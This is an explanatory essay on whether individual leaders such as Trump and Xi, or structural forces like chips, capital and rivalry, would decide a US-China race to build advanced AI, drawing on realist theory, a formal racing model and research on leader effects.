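# How Much Individual Heads of State Could Shape the Outcome of an AI Race

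## What an AI race is and what a head of state can decide in it

An AI race is a competition between states, and between the firms in them, to develop more capable artificial intelligence first, with each competitor afraid of falling behind. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, and their leaders, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both hold powers that directly affect the race. Some people who study it think that computing power, money, companies and mutual suspicion would make any two leaders act in much the same way. Others think that a different person in either office could lead to a different winner, a treaty or a war.

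### The prize and the builders

Experts disagree about what the winner of an AI race would gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their published views into three "doctrines". Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) to gain overwhelming power. They argue that once AI systems take over AI research, human researchers will no longer limit the pace of progress, and even a small lead will widen. In their account, the leading state then uses its lead to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. This gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it can easily neutralise any rival and keep that ability.

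Believers in the extinction doctrine expect progress just as fast, but they doubt that anyone will know how to control a superintelligent system by the time someone builds one, in which case whoever built it first would be the first to lose control. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work, speed up science, and create real dangers of unemployment and mass manipulation, but they do not expect it to let one country overpower the rest.

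How much leaders matter depends partly on which camp is right. If a few months' lead can decide the balance of power, a president's decision to license a chip sale could be historic. If nobody can control what the race produces, what matters is whether a leader chooses to slow down and can get the rival to do the same. If AI is just another large industry, a leader's AI policy matters about as much as their energy or steel policy.

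At least four outcomes are at stake: who leads, how much care developers take, whether the rivals reach a deal, and whether they go to war. A leader may have little influence over one and a great deal over another. For example, a president can order a military strike but can't make a company's researchers more capable.

Governments build little AI themselves. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. He compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, about 33 times as much. The federal figure excludes military spending, so the full gap is somewhat smaller. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure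 of the computing power available to train and run AI, and China had 15 per cent. Companies build most of China's models too, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls them by setting the long-term plan and steering private effort towards state goals.

This division of labour could change. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes four possible arrangements: American companies lead with little regulation, the US government seizes control of development, Chinese organisations surprise the world with a breakthrough, or governments and companies form an international consortium. American practice still looks most like the first. A president would have to choose a government takeover like the Manhattan Project, and several heads of government would have to agree to a consortium. A Chinese breakthrough might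 come from an engineering team that no leader had heard of.

Political scientists use "structure" to mean the conditions any leader of a country would face, including its resources, firms, institutions, rivals and public opinion. In an AI race, these conditions include chips, capital, companies and a capable rival.

### What a leader effect is

Suppose a school appoints a new head teacher and its exam results go up. The town was growing richer, and the previous head had just hired several good maths teachers, so results would probably have risen under the runner-up for the job too. The new head's effect is the difference between the school's actual results and those it would have got under the runner-up, with the same town and staff. That difference may be close to zero even though the new head approved every decision.

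A leader effect is the difference in an outcome between having one leader and having another who could plausibly have held the office in the same circumstances. If Y(a) is the outcome under leader a and Y(b) the outcome under leader b, the leader effect is Y(a) − Y(b). For an event such as war, Y is the probability that it happens. If the chance of war over ten years were 6 per cent under one president and 4 per cent under another (invented numbers), the leader effect would be two percentage points, whether or not a war happened.

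Authority to make a decision therefore does not guarantee a leader effect. If every serious candidate for the presidency would have restricted chip sales to China, the president who signs the restrictions has almost no leader effect on whether they exist, even though the decision is weighty. The size of the effect also depends on whom the leader is compared with. On some point of AI policy, Trump may differ a great deal from Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, but hardly at all from another Republican. The alternative leader must also be plausible, because comparing Xi with a liberal reformer whom the party would never have promoted shows something about the party but very little about Xi.

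Researchers can't observe Y(b), so they have to estimate it. Usually the best they can do is find events, such as a leader's sudden death, that change the leader but leave most other things unchanged.

### Head of state, head of government, party leader

When people ask what a "head of state" could do to an AI race, they generally mean whoever has the final say, and which office that person holds differs from country to country. A head of state formally represents a country, a head of government runs its executive, and a party leader controls a party's organisation. In Britain the king is head of state, while the prime minister is head of government and party leader. The US president is both head of state and head of government, and leads his party only informally.

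Xi is China's head of state because he is its president, but that office carries little power of its own, and the premier, Li Qiang, heads the government. Xi's power comes from two other posts. As general secretary he leads the Communist Party, which chooses senior officials and sets the policy that ministries carry out. As chairman of the Central Military Commission he commands the armed forces, which answer to the party, not the government. Deng Xiaoping dominated Chinese politics through the 1980s without ever being president, premier or general secretary, though he chaired the military commission for most of that decade.

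### The powers of the US president

Six kinds of presidential decision bear most directly on an AI race.

| Decision | What the president can do | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Decide, through the Commerce Department, which chips and chipmaking tools foreign buyers may have | Congress, by passing a law |
| Executive orders | Tell federal agencies what to buy, test and enforce | Courts, if an order exceeds the law; Congress, by law or by withholding money; a later president, by revoking it |
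| Emergency production powers | Make firms put government contracts first; lend to them or buy from them | Congress, which must keep renewing the powers; courts |
| Appointments | Choose cabinet secretaries, agency heads and White House advisers | The Senate, for cabinet secretaries and agency heads; nobody, for most White House advisers |
| Summits | Meet a rival leader and make political commitments | The rival, by declining; the Senate, if the result is a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote |
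| Use of force | Order military strikes or cyber operations | Congress, mostly afterwards, through funding or the 1973 War Powers Resolution |

The president is less constrained than the right-hand column suggests, because Congress can rarely act as fast as he can. Chip exports are an example. The US government has been tightening limits on China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The following month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress authority to block exports of advanced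 AI chips to adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the bill as part of a struggle over who controls export policy.

More than ten months later, Congress was still considering how to rein in chip sales. A president can veto such a law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. But Congress can have influence without winning a vote. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested on 3 December that the president might have no choice but to bargain. Opponents without a majority have less to bargain with. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) recounted how Senate Democrats used a news conference to put pressure on Trump when he met Xi in September 2026, but they could not stop the meeting.

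The main emergency production power is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the powers it gives the president. He can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other orders if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He can also offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, though some of these ordinarily need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million.

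It is unsettled whether any of this would let a president commandeer a data centre or direct the training of a model. Trump has said that existing laws are enough to rein in AI, but experts have warned that nobody has tested such laws on the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The act nonetheless came up in February 2026 in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press).

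Most of these powers will lapse unless Congress extends them. In August the Congressional Research Service said that would happen on 30 September 2026, but by mid-September Phillips was reporting a December expiry. A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the powers by five years and limit the priority-contract power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Since the president declares national emergencies himself, that limit would add a step more than it would stop him. The courts are a harder obstacle. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months.

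### The powers of China's leader

Xi's powers are broader, and the obstacles to them are harder to find in any legal text.

| Decision | What the leader can do | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Party commissions | Set the line on technology, cyberspace and security, which ministries and provinces must follow | The Politburo, on paper; officials who carry it out slowly or only for show |
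| State finance | Steer state banks, investment funds and local budgets towards chips and data centres | Local governments short of money; foreign governments that restrict what the money can buy |
| Direction of firms | Approve or hold back chip imports, investments and product launches | No independent court or legislature; firms, by lobbying or quiet evasion |
| Military command | Order the armed forces into action through the Central Military Commission | The rest of the commission, on paper; commanders whose forces are not ready |

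China's government also directs its firms' chip imports. Lawfare noted that while Congress debated whether Nvidia should sell its chips to China, China was both approving and restricting their import.

Formally, many people could stop Xi. The party's Central Committee elects the general secretary, and the Politburo acts for the committee between meetings. The People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) describes the committee's October meeting. The Politburo presided, Xi reported on its behalf, and 162 full members of the Central Committee heard him and adopted a resolution on party discipline. The communique reports unanimous agreement.

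That unanimity is weak evidence of what members think, since Xi's discipline campaign can end their careers. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimated that the party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members (quoted in Loo, 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, remain active on the seven-member Central Military Commission.

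The more effective resistance comes from below. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi controls the political centre but is frustrated with local officials who feign compliance or stay passive. Officials face punishment for both mistakes and inaction, so they focus on visible activity and report the numbers their superiors want. Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the discipline drive hurts innovation, which needs trial and error, because any misstep can ruin the official who took the risk. Xi can order a national push on AI without anyone's permission, but officials may carry out much less of it than he ordered.

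### Forecasts and terms of office

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the US Constitution bars him from being elected again. The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress every five years, and the next will be in the second half of 2027. Loo reports that Xi is widely expected to secure a fourth term there, which would normally run until 2032.

Some recent forecasts place the most consequential stage of the race within these terms. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its estimates on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks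 will arrive before 2028. Their most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI.

Their simpler calculations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Trump would still have about half a year left in office at the latest of those dates, and most of them are close to the Chinese congress.

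The forecast is uncertain. Less than three months earlier, the group's own models had given under a 4 per cent chance to the AI-driven acceleration that it now infers, and the new forecast could be wrong in the other direction. Other experts have made similar forecasts, though. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports their view that superintelligent AI might come as soon as 2027.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and leading to an international agreement. Companies could begin a pause by themselves, but an agreement between the United States and China would need both leaders. When advanced AI arrives therefore depends partly on their choices.

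If AI develops more slowly, later leaders would make more of the decisions. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies think superintelligence is possible in three to five years, and that other researchers are more sceptical. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), a survey of revised forecasts, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as expecting it by 2030 and includes a section on the many people who doubt all such dates. If it arrived in 2030, Trump's successor would be in office, while Xi would still lead China if the 2027 congress goes as expected.

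## The case that structure decides the race

People who think structure decides the race expect any American president and any Chinese leader to push AI forward about as hard as they can, because each has a rival doing the same and nobody can make the rival stop. People explained rivalries between states this way long before AI.

### States with nobody above them

In *Man, the State and War* (1959), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images". In the first, wars come from human nature and leaders. In the second, they come from the kind of government a state has, and in the third, from anarchy, which in this field means that no higher authority can protect states or enforce their agreements. Waltz thought anarchy set the conditions in which the other two causes operate.

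Two states that want only to be left alone may still arm against each other, because neither can be sure the other will stay peaceful and no higher authority can protect them. If one arms, the other must either match it or rely on its goodwill, and a careful government matches it. Waltz, following Rousseau, argued that a state that wants peace may even start a preventive war, attacking while it is strong because it fears being attacked later when it is weak. In a preface to the 2001 edition, he wrote that states balance against each other because of their shared condition, whether or not anyone is malevolent. He added that the closer the competition, the more states care about gaining more than their rival, and the less they care about their total gain. An AI advance that makes both countries richer can therefore still alarm the one that gains less.

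In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared states to firms in a market. An economist can predict that a shop will cut its prices when the shop next door does, without knowing the owner's character. By the same logic, even a president who dislikes AI or has no interest in it would have to keep up with China.

### A race between identical players

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a similar argument with a mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

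A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are about equally capable, so a small cut in safety can win the race.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected value by ε/*n*.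 The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut it. Its safety level is then its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

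| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding more teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a large field is probably a strong team that didn't need to take shortcuts.

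Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to take desperate risks. This is in tension with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which lists secrecy among the dangers of racing because it makes public debate harder. It also warns that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy has no downside in the model because the teams never negotiate, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy in practice can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

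The teams in the model are equally hostile to one another, hold the same values and make decisions in the same way, so swapping the leaders of any two teams would change nothing. The model therefore shows that a disaster can be likely even if no leader is reckless, but it can't show that leaders don't matter, because it assumes there are no differences between them.

### Where a leader could enter the model

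Individual leaders could most obviously affect the race through their enmity towards rivals. Some might think a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, and others only half as bad. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving both leaders' enmity from the higher level to the lower reduces the risk of catastrophe from 50 per cent to zero.

Changing one leader at a time is more realistic. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out. Solving the two-team case with μ = 1, no information, and enmities of 1 and 0.5 gives a disaster risk of about 28 per cent. The milder leader's team raises its safety from 0.50 to 0.78. The hostile team raises its own to 0.68, because it is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from an unsafe AI. Changing one leader therefore cuts the risk by nearly half, though the milder leader's team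 wins only about 40 per cent of the time.

A leader's appetite for risk can also affect the outcome. Every team in the model maximises its average payoff, and a leader who likes to gamble, or who doesn't believe the warnings, would choose less safety than those teams do. Pressure could have the same effect on ordinary people. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

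A defender of the structural view can reply that enmity depends little on who is president. How bad a rival's victory would be depends on what the rival could do with it, and every president would read much the same intelligence reports. That may be right, but it is a claim about leaders and needs evidence. If two plausible presidents could have different levels of enmity, then who is president affects the risk of disaster, and perhaps who wins the race.

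*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives the structural side some support. In the experiment, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

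The researchers measured players' attitudes to risk separately and had predicted that these would affect how people played, but they found no significant effect. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

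These patterns came from exploratory analysis of 338 participants who were not heads of state. Personality may also have played a part, since people who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later. A leader's first move might matter for the same reason, especially if the rival copies it.

### Chips, power stations and people

A leader also inherits most of what a race requires. The American lead in computing power and private investment that Segal described took years to build, and no president could create or destroy it in a few months. Companies decide how fast to train new models, and they compete with each other as well as with China.

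Electricity may be the slowest part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. He wrote that China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total, while American capacity had hardly grown. American projects can spend a decade in environmental review and permitting, which is longer than two presidential terms.

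China's leader has inherited different problems. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's AI chip gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip, and he thought Western labs had much of the key talent. He also thought better algorithms accounted for at least half of AI progress, so money and power stations alone would not close the gap.

These limits explain much of why the United States and China are ahead of everyone else, but less about the competition between the two, because leaders can quickly redirect resources that are slow to build. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, for example, did not require a new factory. Leaders may also be able to change lab security quickly. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that someone could pass on the essential algorithmic secrets in a one-hour call, so a government that failed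 to protect them could quickly lose an advantage that had taken years to build.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

The same essays contain one of the best-known structural arguments about AI. Aschenbrenner starts from the dominance doctrine, the idea that the first state to build superintelligence can overpower the rest. He compares that state's military advantage to the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks AI could produce a comparable gap within a year or two, and that even a few months might be enough.

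If that is true, he argues, a treaty between equals would not hold. By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had so many warheads that neither would have gained much by cheating by a few, so both could accept cuts. A country that secretly broke an AI treaty could win everything, and each side would know that the other was tempted. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead, use some of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment, and offer China a deal once it is clear that China can't win.

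The step from military advantage to an unstable treaty is a structural argument in Waltz's sense, because it would work the same way with any two leaders. But the argument for an American victory rests on the Chinese Communist Party's record of repression, which is a point about types of government, Waltz's second image. The plan also needs a president who gets ahead and then chooses to slow down, and another president could use the same lead to get further ahead.

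The two-year lead may be out of reach. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads are that short, the United States may never have the spare time the plan depends on. That would make the race more dangerous and leave even a cautious president less room to be careful.

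### Several options, and who survives choosing badly

The main objection to this view is that structure leaves leaders to choose among several options. A president who fears China's progress can fund American labs, restrict chip exports, sabotage Chinese data centres or propose a treaty. These responses to the same rivalry could end very differently.

Waltz accepted part of this. He called anarchy the "permissive" cause of war, the reason war is always possible, and looked to leaders and governments for the immediate causes of particular wars. Pechlivanis (2012), in *Anarchy and War*, an essay written at Aberystwyth University, applies to anarchy an argument that Waltz had made about human nature. Waltz had said that human nature can't explain the First World War, because it was the same in the peaceful year of 1910 as in 1914. But there was no world government in either year, so anarchy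 can't explain the difference either. Pechlivanis also cites the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who wrote in 1992 that "anarchy is what states make of it", since states under anarchy cooperate as well as fight.

Structuralists argue that selection should make leaders behave alike over time, even if they start out quite different. States that ignore what their rivals are doing lose ground, and governments notice and copy whoever is winning. Waltz made this argument about states, but it extends easily to leaders. Voters and parties tend to reject candidates who seem likely to leave the country vulnerable, and a leader who makes a bad mistake may lose office to someone who will correct it.

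The selection argument is weak on timing. Selection needs several rounds to work, and if the forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 or 2028 are right, there may not be another round before the most important decisions. Selection may also make leaders more alike by making them all more reckless. A leader who takes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and avoids it will look more successful than a careful leader who comes second. In the unequal version of the model above, the hostile leader's team wins about 60 per cent of the time.

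### A race, or a story about one

Other critics doubt that the race is a fixed fact. Abiri lists Paul Scharre, who wrote *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), among the scholars who challenge the arms-race narrative. If they are right, leaders are partly acting on a story that they and their advisers chose to believe.

Abiri leaves open whether the race is real and asks what politicians and companies use it for. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that the belief is wrong even for someone who cares only about winning, because leads don't last, good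 rules often help innovation, and unregulated AI gives enemies better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The rivalry is real, since both governments are spending money and restricting chips because of it. People can still dispute whether the winner would take everything and whether the other side would refuse to slow down. Aschenbrenner's essays show how much can depend on a guess about whether the other side would slow down. In 2024 he expected an enormous Chinese effort "if and when" the Communist Party recognised the importance of advanced AI, so he was urging the United States to race against a programme he did not think had properly begun. If a country acts on such a guess, it can provoke the effort it feared.

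If every plausible president believed in the race, that belief would be part of the structure even if it were mistaken, because replacing one president with another would change nothing. A leader can, however, question a belief much faster than anyone can build a power station. But the first leader to stop believing in the race would still face a rival who believed in it, and would have to convince that rival with no higher authority to guarantee any promise between them.

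## The case that individual leaders decide it, and under what conditions

Political scientists who emphasise leaders accept that rivals and resources limit what anyone in office can do, but they think they can say roughly when those limits leave room for very different choices. Byman and Pollack (2001) make this case directly against Waltz in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*.

The case for individual leaders begins with Prussia in January 1762. After six years of war against France, Austria and Russia, Prussia was close to defeat, and its enemies planned to break it up. Then Empress Elizabeth of Russia died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, so he made peace and ordered his armies home. Russia had the same army, borders and rivals under both rulers, so those structural factors can't explain why it stopped fighting.

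Waltz thought human nature was too constant to explain particular wars. Byman and Pollack reply that people differ greatly in aggression, greed and appetite for risk, and that the person in charge changes often.

Their best comparison is between Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Hafiz al-Asad of Syria, dictators who both expected more American and Israeli pressure once the Soviet Union could no longer protect them. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990. Asad joined the American-led coalition against Saddam, reduced Syria's involvement in terrorism and cautiously considered peace with Israel. Iraq, unlike Syria, had large debts from its war with Iran and a rich, weak neighbour. But Saddam had also already started one war by choice, whereas Asad had repeatedly backed away from war.

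### When leaders have the most influence

Byman and Pollack offer thirteen hypotheses, three of which are about when leaders matter most. The first is that leaders matter more when power is concentrated in one person's hands. Where parliaments, armies and ministries are strong, a leader has to bargain with them, so personality has less effect on the result.

The second condition is that the pressures on a leader conflict or are ambiguous. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the Foreign Office advised Margaret Thatcher not to send a task force, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the Treasury worried about the cost. The United States wanted a diplomatic solution. Thatcher went to war anyway, and Byman and Pollack think another prime minister might well have negotiated.

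The third condition is that circumstances are changing quickly, because one person can react faster than a legislature or a bureaucracy.

An AI race could meet all three conditions. China meets the first better than the United States does, though a US president has fairly wide discretion over chip exports. The second applies in both countries, because leaders have reason to speed up for fear of falling behind and to slow down for fear of losing control of AI. The third will also apply if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 or 2028.

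But fast change doesn't always give leaders more choice. Good Authority, a political science website, argues that leaders matter least when decisions are routine and when, as the political scientist Robert Jervis put it, the "room is on fire", because everyone runs from a burning room. Leaders matter most between those extremes, when several courses of action look reasonable. An AI emergency might leave a leader more choice than a fire does, since even a president who learned that China was three months from superintelligence would still have several options.

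Byman and Pollack also argue that leaders help to create the structure that they and their successors face. German industrialists and naval officers formed a lobby for a bigger fleet only after Kaiser Wilhelm II had decided to build the fleet. In the early 1900s, they lobbied so hard that the government found it difficult to back out of its naval rivalry with Britain. A president who subsidises data centres could create a similar lobby, which would be part of the structure the next president faces.

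The way they chose their cases weakens their evidence. The cases include Hitler, Napoleon and Bismarck, and they concentrate on wars, as they admit. Studying the most extraordinary leaders in history shows that leaders can matter, but not how often they do. Natural experiments are better evidence on that question because they don't depend on choosing famous names.

### Two questions about one decision

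In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated two questions that people often confuse. "Action dispensability" is whether the outcome would have been different without the person's act, and "actor dispensability" is whether someone else in the same position would have acted the same way. To answer the second question, he suggested imagining how the other people available would have behaved in comparable circumstances.

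Suppose China's leader proposes to the US president that both countries stop training more powerful AI models for a year and let inspectors into each other's data centres. The president can accept or refuse.

Greenstein's first question is how much the president's answer would change the chance of a real slowdown. Even if the president accepts, China might cheat, Congress might refuse to pay for inspections, or companies might move their work abroad. A slowdown could also follow a refusal, because the companies might pause by themselves. If the chance of a slowdown is *q*₁ when the president accepts and *q*₀ when the president refuses, then *q*₁ − *q*₀ measures how much the president's answer matters.

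His second question is how likely different presidents would be to accept. If president *a* would accept with probability *p*ₐ and president *b* with probability *p*ᵦ, the leader effect on the chance of a slowdown is

(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The two parts multiply, so the leader effect is small if either part is small. These invented numbers show how:

| Situation | *p*ₐ | *p*ᵦ | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Leader effect |
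|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The presidents differ and a deal would probably change things | 70% | 20% | 45% | 5% | 20 points |
| The presidents differ but China would probably cheat | 70% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| A deal could work but both presidents would almost certainly refuse | 4% | 2% | 45% | 5% | 0.8 points |

Structural arguments about AI usually claim that one of the two parts is close to zero. Aschenbrenner's belief that an AI treaty between equals wouldn't hold concerns the first part. Waltz's comparison of states to competing shops concerns the second, since it implies that any president would refuse. Someone who thinks leaders matter has to disagree with both.

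The formula leaves out the possibility that China would respond differently to the two presidents. Byman and Pollack think that other states react to a leader's character, and that predictable leaders have stronger alliances because others can trust them. Trust could also matter in a deal between rivals. Suppose both presidents are 50 per cent likely to accept, but acceptance leads to a slowdown 45 per cent of the time under the one China trusts and 25 per cent of the time under the other. If the chance of a slowdown after a refusal is still 5 per cent, the overall chances are 25 and 15 per cent, a leader effect of ten points. China might also not make the offer to a president it expected to break the deal.

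### How vetting makes leaders alike

Whether two plausible presidents would act differently depends partly on how a country chooses its presidents. Gautam Mukunda, then at Harvard Business School, developed a theory about this in his 2012 book *Indispensable*.

Mukunda told Fox, in *Being the Best Leader for the Situation*, that organisations don't choose leaders at random. They watch candidates for years and drop those whose views or behaviour they dislike, a process he calls filtration. After a long filtration, the remaining candidates are much alike, so it makes little difference which of them wins. The Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered* gives the example of Jack Welch, the celebrated head of General Electric. On Mukunda's theory, if Welch hadn't been there, another executive would have done very similar things.

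Some leaders get around the filtering process because they are famous or rich, or because a crisis brings them in. The process hasn't weeded out their unusual qualities, so they vary more than filtered leaders do and might be brilliant or disastrous. Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Do presidents need experience?*, report Mukunda's view that such leaders are likely to have more impact, but that it is harder to predict whether the impact will be good or bad. Rao, in *The Paradox of Leader Selection*, calls one result of the theory a paradox: the more effort people put into choosing a leader, the less it matters whom they choose.

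Party selection could greatly reduce the differences between possible leaders. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity towards a rival runs from 0 to 1. If possible leaders are spread evenly over that range, two picked at random differ by 0.33 on average. If a party rejects everyone outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the average difference falls to about 0.07.

Filtration doesn't necessarily make leaders safe. A party might accept only candidates with enmity between 0.8 and 1. These candidates would differ just as little from one another, but two leaders at 0.9 would face a 44 per cent chance of disaster in the two-team version of the model where nobody knows any team's capability. Replacing either leader with another candidate from the same party would hardly help.

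Mukunda tested the theory mainly on American presidents, comparing their careers with historians' rankings. He found that unfiltered presidents were more often near the top or the bottom. But rankings are a rough measure of a leader's effect, because historians may rate presidents highly for governing in dramatic times. Mukunda's case studies also depend on disputed judgements. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012) questions his description of Thomas Jefferson's role in the Louisiana Purchase as "minimal". Mukunda classes Jefferson as a filtered president, so if Jefferson's role was larger, the case counts against the theory.

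Donald Trump's first election fits the theory well. He had never held public office or served in the military, and he won the Republican nomination against senators and governors. His second election fits less well, because by 2024 he was no longer untested. Voters and party officials had watched him for nine years, four of them in the White House. Republicans still chose an unconventional candidate, because many of them had come to want what was unusual about him. Kamala Harris had a more typical career, as a prosecutor, senator and vice-president, yet she became the Democratic nominee without winning a primary that year.

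Xi Jinping seems to be an exception to Mukunda's theory. Under that theory, a thoroughly filtered leader should govern much as another senior official would have. China should be the clearest case of filtration, because Communist Party officials usually spend decades moving up through counties, provinces and ministries while their superiors assess them. Xi was a deputy county party secretary in 1982 and became general secretary thirty years later. Yet China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi broke with the recent custom of stepping down after two terms.

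One possible reason is that ambitious officials hide their views until nobody can punish them. In that case filtration only makes candidates look alike, and their differences appear once the winner has power. Another is that senior party figures wanted a stronger leader to deal with corruption and infighting, and that any successor would have centralised power to some extent. The first explanation implies a large leader effect and the second a smaller one, and Xi's career is compatible with both. Xi now has so much influence over promotions that his preferences will partly shape the filter that produces his successor.

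### Credit that belongs to the situation

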